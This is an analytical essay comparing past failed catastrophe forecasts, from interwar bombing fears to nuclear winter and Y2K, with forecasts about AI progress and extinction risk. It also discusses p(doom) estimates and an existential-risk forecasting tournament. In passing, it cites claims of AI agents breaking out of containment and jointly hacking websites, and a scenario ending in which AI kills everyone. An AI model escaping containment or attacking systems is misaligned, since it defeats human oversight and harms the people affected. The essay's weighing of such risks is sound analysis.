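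When the war came, bombers did get through to Warsaw, London, Hamburg and Dresden, but bombs killed far fewer people than experts had expected. In 1937 British planners thought a German air attack lasting sixty days might kill 600,000 people, but bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in the whole war. Neither side dropped poison gas on the other's cities, and radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935, helped defenders find incoming bombers. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and that tanks and aircraft together caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

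So Baldwin overestimated the weapon and underestimated how well people would adapt to it. Timing may also have helped, because the first atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima three months after the war in Europe ended.

### Nuclear war within ten years

Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, reports that the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" in 1960 that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Snow did use that word, but only for what would happen if governments did not agree to restrict nuclear weapons. Speaking to American scientists that December, he said that such an agreement would carry some risk, because the other side might cheat. Without one, the arms race would speed up, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and within ten "some of those bombs are going off".

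Snow made a statistical argument that if enough countries had enough bombs, some would eventually go off through accident, folly or madness. He had been worrying about the spread of the bomb since at least 1954, when he wrote in The Spectator that scientists knew other countries would soon have it.

China tested its first bomb in 1964, as Snow expected. Governments only partly met his condition, because they restricted testing in 1963 but kept enlarging their arsenals. Yet no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or in war since 1945. Better engineering helped, as the United States began fitting its weapons in the 1960s with locks that open only with a code. So did luck. Four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a disaster.

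Mueller thinks either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated. A rough calculation suggests a third possibility. If "certainty" means a 95% chance of such an explosion within ten years, and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is about 26%. The table shows how likely 66 years without one would be at that rate and at lower ones.

| Risk per year | Chance of 66 years without an explosion |
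|---|---|
| 26% | About 1 in 400 million |
| 5% | 3% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

Snow's rate was therefore far too high, but people who overstated the danger could still have been right to call it serious. A risk of 1% a year is consistent with what has happened, and over a century it gives a 63% chance of at least one explosion.

*Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) collects other forecasts from the period. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capability by 1964. Five countries had one by then, and only nine did sixty years later. Before China had the bomb, the director of the CIA said that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable". Mueller argues that nuclear weapons spread slowly because they are expensive, hard to make and provocative to own, so most countries that could have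 built them chose not to.

Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. He said this in a private conversation that a former student, Francis Boyle, later published, though Mueller calls it a proclamation. Morgenthau gave no date, but he told Boyle that he did not expect to live to see the war and was afraid Boyle might. He thought the international system was too unstable to last. He was right about that, but the system ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union and without the war he had predicted.

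Mueller argues that this war lacked a motive. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found in the archives that Soviet war plans all assumed NATO would attack first. On this view, memories of the Second World War were enough to keep the peace, and nuclear weapons made little difference.

This is a good answer to fears of a deliberate Soviet invasion, but it doesn't deal with accidents. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Such a mistake could start a war that nobody wants. Nina Tannenwald, replying to Mueller in *Foreign Affairs*, compared relying on such escapes to Russian roulette. A writer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2012) likewise feared that new superpowers might handle a future standoff "less luckily" than the Cuban missile crisis.

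### Famine and scarcity

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. In the first edition he predicted famines in the 1970s in which "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever anyone did. Later editions say "the 1970s and 1980s". Ehrlich also reportedly said in a lecture that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000, a famous line that does not appear in the book.

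Ehrlich reasoned that the world's population was doubling about every 35 years and that harvests could not keep up. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere. But the world's death rate fell, although he had written that nothing could prevent it from rising substantially.

Farmers had already begun to adapt when Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968. Plant breeders had developed short wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Families also began having fewer children, and the growth rate of the world's population has been falling since the 1960s. Ehrlich had projected population growth forward while treating food production as nearly fixed. Fear of overpopulation also led the Indian government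 to sterilise millions of people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) usually appears on the same lists, but it is a different kind of book. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists. They used a computer model to simulate population, food, industry, pollution and resources up to 2100.

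The prediction people most often attribute to it is that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. These dates come from a table of how long known reserves would last. If a reserve would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, it will last

ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years

For oil, *s* was 31 years and *r* was 3.9%, which gives 20 years. The book repeated the calculation for reserves five times as large:

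| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left if use grows | Years left if use grows and reserves are five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |

Critics took their dates from the table's third column and ignored the fourth. *The Limits to Growth* did not predict that any resource would run out on schedule, because it assumed rising prices would slow use first. Still, the dates in the fourth column have passed too, so the table was a poor guide to scarcity. Reserves include only what companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow as companies explore and improve their methods. The world has burned more than a trillion barrels of oil since 1972, yet known reserves are now more than three times the book's figure.

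The book's main conclusion was conditional and covered a much longer period. If existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would probably then fall sharply. In the model's standard run, industry starts to decline in the first half of the twenty-first century, as more and more capital goes into obtaining scarce resources. Doubling the resources led to a collapse caused by pollution instead. With limits on population and investment, the model settled into a steady state.

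In the standard run, industry and food production kept growing for decades, so Landau-Taylor's point that food, metals and fuels are far more abundant now than in 1972 does little to test it. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared several runs with what had happened since. The closest matches were a run with doubled resources and one with rapid technical progress, but the runs had only just begun to diverge. Economists and a group at Sussex University raised a more serious objection within a year or so of the model's publication. They argued that the collapse was built into the model, because it let demand grow exponentially while capping what technology could do. This objection weakens the case for expecting a collapse, but it is too early to list the standard run as a failed prediction.

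### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is difficult to judge because nobody has observed the war that would cause it. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the TTAPS model, named after their initials. They argued that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire and send up huge amounts of black smoke. Sunlight would warm the smoke and help keep it aloft. Soot that rose above the weather would stay there for a long time because no rain could wash it out, and the ground below would grow dark and cold.

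Smoke with an optical depth of τ lets through a fraction e^(−τ) of direct sunlight, which is about 14% when τ is 2 and about 2% when τ is 4. In the model, a 5,000-megaton war lowered average land temperatures from 13°C to about −23°C within weeks. Even 100 megatons could bring freezing temperatures in summer if the bombs fell on major cities. Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 other scientists wrote in a companion paper that they could not exclude human extinction.

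The TTAPS model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over dry land, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. When researchers added winds and oceans, the predicted cooling shrank. By 1990 the TTAPS team had lowered its own estimate to an average of 10 to 20°C over land in northern mid-latitudes in summer, with drops of up to 35°C in some places. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the other large studies of the 1980s also moderated the most extreme figures but still found catastrophic cooling. Edward Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer", but according to Ross, Teller did not directly contradict the prediction of cooling. He argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know.

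In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, Sagan applied the idea to Kuwait's oil wells, warning that if Iraq set fire to them, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells, and some burned until November. Under the smoke it was dark at noon and several degrees colder than normal, but the smoke did not disrupt Asia's harvests.

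Scientists who flew through the smoke that spring concluded that the forecast failed because the fires produced less smoke than expected, and the smoke was less black, did not rise high, and soon left the air. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes. Landau-Taylor counts the Kuwait fires as evidence against nuclear winter, which is partly fair, because they show that black smoke does not always rise into the stratosphere on its own. But hundreds of separate burning wells in a desert don't heat the air above them as one huge city fire might. That June, the volcano Pinatubo in the Philippines did put particles into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree.

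Wildfires in western Canada in 2017 provided a better test. Their smoke entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres and rose to about 23 over two months as sunlight heated the soot. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite data on this smoke as evidence that soot can lift itself. Landau-Taylor cites the same fires for the opposite conclusion, because the smoke disappeared faster than models had predicted. Both are right about the observations, since the smoke rose as the theory requires but lasted about 40% less time than a standard model implied.

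### The dispute over soot

The current argument about nuclear winter is mostly over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed the war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C for several years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire itself instead of assuming how much soot would rise that high. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was hard to distinguish from natural variation.

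Robock's group objected that Reisner's group had modelled a thinly built suburb and stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, before a firestorm could develop. Reisner's group replied that more fuel would not necessarily send more soot to high altitude, because dense rubble may burn slowly for lack of air.

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

area burned × fuel per square metre × soot per kilogram of fuel × share that rises above the rain

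Here are two sets of assumptions for 100 fires of 10 square kilometres each, with all the fuel burning. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Dense city | Thinly built suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 150 kg | 10 kg |
| Soot produced from the fuel | 2% | 2% |
| Share that rises above the rain | 80% | 5% |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 2.4 million tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

The totals differ by a factor of 240, although the number and size of the fires are the same. Similarly, in a 2020 study from Livermore, the soot stayed low and soon washed out when there was little fuel, but with a lot of fuel it reached the stratosphere and cooled the world for about four years.

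Ross thinks the disagreement follows institutional interests. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a large arsenal, play them down. This is a reason to look closely at the laboratories' assumptions, but it can't show which simulation is right. The Livermore study also fits his explanation poorly, since it came from a weapons laboratory and found that serious cooling was possible. Landau-Taylor stresses that Sagan's side had political aims too.

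The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist now, and proposed scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and a single warhead. Committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

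The committee found large uncertainties at every step, especially in what would burn, how much soot it would make and how high the plumes would rise. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. Ross reports that existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

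The nuclear winter hypothesis is unsettled. Later research has replaced the 1983 temperature estimates, and Sagan's forecast for Kuwait was wrong, but neither shows that burning cities could not cool the planet. Landau-Taylor suggests that the evidence has overturned the hypothesis, but the National Academies do not go that far. Even the more severe recent estimates are of mass famine rather than extinction. One 2022 study estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, which would leave about three billion alive.

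### Warnings that helped to prevent the disaster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The gases drift up unchanged until sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far worse than anyone had forecast. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the gases. Scientists now expect the layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. In one simulation without any controls on the gases,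 two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

Landau-Taylor lists replacing ozone-depleting gases among the problems that industry proved able to solve. Companies did develop the substitutes, but they did so because of a scientific warning and a treaty. The warning should therefore be counted as a success, not a false alarm.

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a less clear case. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some faults got through, including one that caused a British hospital laboratory to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because its computer got their ages wrong. Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Defenders of the spending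 reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere. Prevention probably explains why banks and power companies had little trouble, but the predictions of general collapse look exaggerated.

### Sorting the failures

Most of these cases had more than one cause, so the last column gives the main one first.

| Warning | What it said was at stake | Why the disaster did not happen |
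|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, 1932 | European civilisation | Weaker mechanism, then adaptation |
| Snow, 1960 | The places where bombs went off | Overstated risk, with some prevention and luck |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions of lives | Adaptation |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Much of the world's population and industry | Too early to judge |
| Ozone, 1974 | Protection from ultraviolet light | Prevention |
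| Morgenthau, 1979 | The countries in a nuclear war, at least | Missing motive or luck |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Most people, and possibly the species | No such war has tested it |
| Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Harvests in South Asia | Missing mechanism |
| Y2K | Services that depend on computers | Prevention, with some exaggeration |

None of these is a clear case of a date set too early. Kelvin's estimate for the Sun is a better example, since the Sun will die but has far longer left than he thought. A forecast belongs in this category only if there is reason to believe the disaster is still coming, because otherwise any failed prophet could claim to have been early.

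Very few of the forecasts were about human extinction. The scientists who wrote about nuclear winter said only that they could not rule out extinction. Mueller quotes a bolder statement from Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of the three happened. Russell had left out the possibility that rival governments would keep their weapons for decades without using them.

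### A reassurance that failed

Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Newspaper reports differ in their exact wording, but share the word "moonshine". He had been less dismissive thirty years earlier, when he joked that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares.

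Rutherford had good evidence. His colleagues in Cambridge had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each successful hit released far more energy than the proton carried. But nuclei repel protons, so almost all the protons missed, and the experiment as a whole used much more energy than it produced. He was right about this method, which has never become a source of power.

Ernest Rutherford had not considered a reaction that could keep itself going. Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times* and was annoyed by it. By his own later account, he saw how such a reaction might work within weeks, while waiting to cross a London street. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply. Szilard did not know which element would do this. Chemists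 in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

Baldwin relied on a mechanism that turned out to be weaker than he thought. Rutherford made the opposite mistake by ruling out a result because he knew of no mechanism that could produce it. He was the leading authority on the nucleus, yet Szilard, who had never worked in nuclear physics, saw the gap in his argument almost at once.

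## How predictions about AI itself have turned out

Some early AI researchers expected too much of their field, the opposite of Rutherford's mistake. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but the machines of 1985 could do very little of it. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century either. Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

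These forecasts were about what machines would be able to do. A forecast of harm adds a claim about what will happen to people as a result, so it can be wrong even if the machines are built when predicted. Simon's mistake is a reason to be careful about dates, but it wasn't a false alarm, because he wasn't warning anyone.

### From too early to too late

Forecasters who had learned to discount bold claims about AI have recently done badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world politics, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who took their "within six months" to mean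 six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
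| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but even he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. Research mathematics surprised people even more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

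He offers two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees the earlier rise of two points and expects the score to go from 10% to only 12% in the same time.

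Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report Landau-Taylor criticised, decided in less than two months that one of her own forecasts was much too conservative. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best result then was about five hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) had reported an estimate of 12 hours for a newer model in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long.

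Some prominent forecasts did predict progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve forecasts and had graded five by August. The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site covers the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it probably overstates how often forecasters expect too much. Its verdicts are also debatable. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged a prediction much like Altman's to be fairly accurate, because coding agents were already working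 on their own for long stretches.

*AI 2027*, a scenario written in 2025, describes AI automating programming and going on to reach superintelligence during 2027. People who helped write it have since compared it with events. In February they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes sixteen months. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than forecast, but the best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Its predictions were months too early, a smaller error than that of many AI researchers surveyed in 2024, whose predictions were decades too late.

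Most of these successes are on tests with fixed answers. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that abilities spread slowly from the laboratory to the economy. It is also a reason not to predict harm from test scores alone.

### Warnings about harm

Before Yudkowsky warned of extinction from AI, he warned of it from nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He thought that people would almost certainly misuse it deliberately, and that it could destroy the planet. He hoped superintelligence would be developed first.

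*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several of Yudkowsky's confident forecasts that turned out badly. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding deep insights and writing a program that could rewrite itself. The systems that companies built needed huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

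Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the bad examples. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had been very young, had called his 2001 date only a guess, and had long since disowned what he wrote in those years. Garfinkel later answered that this was not an ordinary youthful error, because few young people conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone, then found an organisation and work for years to prevent it. He also thought the earlier prediction closely resembled Yudkowsky's present forecast about AI. But he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky.

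A more interesting reply in the discussion of Garfinkel's post was that original thinking leads to a mixed record, since people who never make large claims don't make large mistakes. On this view, Yudkowsky is a good guide to which arguments deserve attention, even if his probabilities are too high. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but thought it still mattered a lot whether the risk was 5% or 99%. He put his own estimate for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

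The nanotechnology forecast failed because the machines never arrived, so nobody learned whether people would have misused them. The failure is good evidence that Yudkowsky can be badly overconfident about timing, but weaker evidence against his warning about AI, because AI has gained abilities sooner than most people expected.

People also cite OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as a false alarm. In February 2019 the company announced this program, which could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI described the delay as an experiment in responsible release and had never predicted a catastrophe. It was too worried about GPT-2 but right to expect that people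 would use AI to deceive. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, describes scammers who used AI-generated fakes of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that even cautious computer scientists would have agreed twenty years ago that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment, worked together to hack websites and solved the Clay Institute's problems. He thinks that time has come, and objects to people who replace each sign with a harder one as soon as it appears. His objection is fair against anyone who named those signs, but they were meant as early signs of a takeover, which is still a forecast.

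### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most systematic attempt to forecast extinction ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast in four stages and debated their reasons in teams. The institute paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because it could not pay them for being right about 2100. The organisers hoped this would also identify the people with the best judgement about the distant future. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, or they may only have known what most participants thought.

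The participants counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. This table gives their median estimates, and its AI figures come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

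The experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and people who already feared extinction may have been more willing to spend months discussing it.

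By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
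| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, though they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting hydrogen to be cheaper than it is and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than has been. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than predictions that simply assumed nothing would change or existing trends would continue.

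Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, so people who feared extinction did about as well at short-term forecasting as people who dismissed it. This weakens the argument for accepting the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their general record, but it doesn't favor the experts either. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the institute could have missed a modest connection, though more answers are due in 2030.

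Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledged that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term results that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. Someone could know how fast AI test scores will rise without knowing whether a superintelligence would share our goals.

### What a p(doom) figure measures

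A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Shendruk lists figures ranging from "above zero" for Sam Altman to more than 95% for Yudkowsky, and calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign. Insurers can estimate the risk of a plane crash from a century of flights, but no comparable record exists for AI extinction. Shendruk adds that averaging many baseless estimates produces an average that is also baseless.

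A p(doom) measures how strongly someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is worth knowing even though it isn't a measured frequency. Words are less precise than numbers, and in 1773 Parisians panicked after Lalande called a collision with a comet "possible". Averaging forecasts can also be useful. The tournament's median forecasts were clearly more accurate than a typical participant's on questions with known answers, but nobody can check whether this also holds for extinction.

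Some p(doom) figures also assume that very advanced AI gets built, as Hinton's higher estimate may have done. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish the chance of extinction this century from the chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. If AI could cause extinction only after reaching that level, then

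P(extinction by AI) = P(transformative AI arrives) × P(extinction, if it arrives)

Suppose someone puts the last term at 10%. Their p(doom) is 1.3% if they think transformative AI has a 13% chance of arriving this century, and 9% if they think it has a 90% chance, even though they consider the AI equally dangerous in both cases.

A mistake about capability can therefore distort an estimate of harm. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their original 0.38% gives about 1.5%, still half the experts' figure. So unless the true multiple was much larger than four, the superforecasters were also less worried than the experts about what such an AI would do.

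The format of the question also affects people's estimates. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had thought about the subject before. Even an effect a thousandth as large would exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

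A definite event and date at least make a forecast possible to check. These are the dates of some that are still open:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2030 | AI kills everyone, in one of the two endings of *AI 2027* |
| End of the decade | AI might kill everyone, according to what Coxon says its developers believe |
| End of 2030 | 0.0001% chance of extinction by AI (tournament superforecasters) |
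| September 2036 | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans (Hubinger) |
| 2100 | 0.38% chance of extinction by AI (tournament superforecasters) |
| 2100 | 3% chance of extinction by AI (tournament domain experts) |

Even these forecasts will be hard to score. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and the experts' 3% will score 0.0009. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so one ordinary question would affect a forecaster's record far more than the disagreement over extinction. Forecasters usually show that their small probabilities are sound by making many of them. If someone gives a 3% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about three should happen. Forecasts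 of human extinction can't be tested this way because it can happen only once.

Other well-known estimates have no date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey's main question about this risk had no deadline. Paul Christiano's recent warning also has no specific year by which it could be judged wrong. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

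## Whether past false alarms make AI catastrophe less likely

Many people doubt warnings about AI because earlier warnings of catastrophe were wrong. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, treats fear of AI as the latest example of a long habit of alarmism. Besides Baldwin and Morgenthau, he quotes three prominent people from the 1940s. H. G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life" was close and unavoidable. The American diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected a worse war than the one that had just ended. Mueller argues that alarmists later turned to the rise of Japan, then to China and terrorism, and to AI when those fears subsided.

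Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich. It calls both men fatalists who persuaded many well-intentioned, logical people that events were already out of control and that they could only wait for death. It adds that false alarms do harm, since fear of overpopulation led to China's one-child policy and the sterilisations in India, and a pause in AI research could delay drugs that would save lives. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* goes further, calling AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

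The argument from failed prophecy runs as follows:

1. Warnings that AI will end humanity belong with past predictions of catastrophe.
2. Nearly all of those predictions failed.
3. So the warnings about AI will probably fail too.

The argument from past false alarms works best as a claim about people. Wells, Toynbee and Ehrlich were intelligent and well informed, and they convinced many of their contemporaries. If people find arguments for catastrophe convincing whether or not one is coming, then many people's belief in the argument about AI is weak evidence that it is right. A sceptic may hope to reject predictions of doom without finding the error in each, as a patent clerk can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. But the sceptic has only a list of past cases where the clerk has a law of physics, so the argument depends heavily on which cases are included.

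### Which past alarms count?

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Mueller's mixes predictions of extinction with predictions of lesser dangers. Wells predicted the end of all life, but Grew and Toynbee predicted a war, and hardly anyone thought Japan's economic success would cause human extinction. Mueller also includes Schell, who argued in *The Fate of the Earth* that people would soon have to choose between destroying themselves and getting rid of nuclear weapons. People have done neither, which counts against "soon", but Schell was urging a choice more than making a forecast.

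Other sceptics have compared fear of AI with old fears about coffee. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and finds it baffling. He argues that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. In reply, he lists dangers that people underestimated until they had hurt many: tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin, global warming, al-Qaeda, and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War. He adds that the fear of coffee had some basis. Monarchs thought coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

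But Alexander picked his examples too. To argue from such lists, sceptics would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and their opponents would have to show the reverse. Alexander concedes that nobody has shown either and that it may be impossible to do so. He also concedes that people on his own side argue in much the same way when they cite Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as a reason to think superintelligence is possible.

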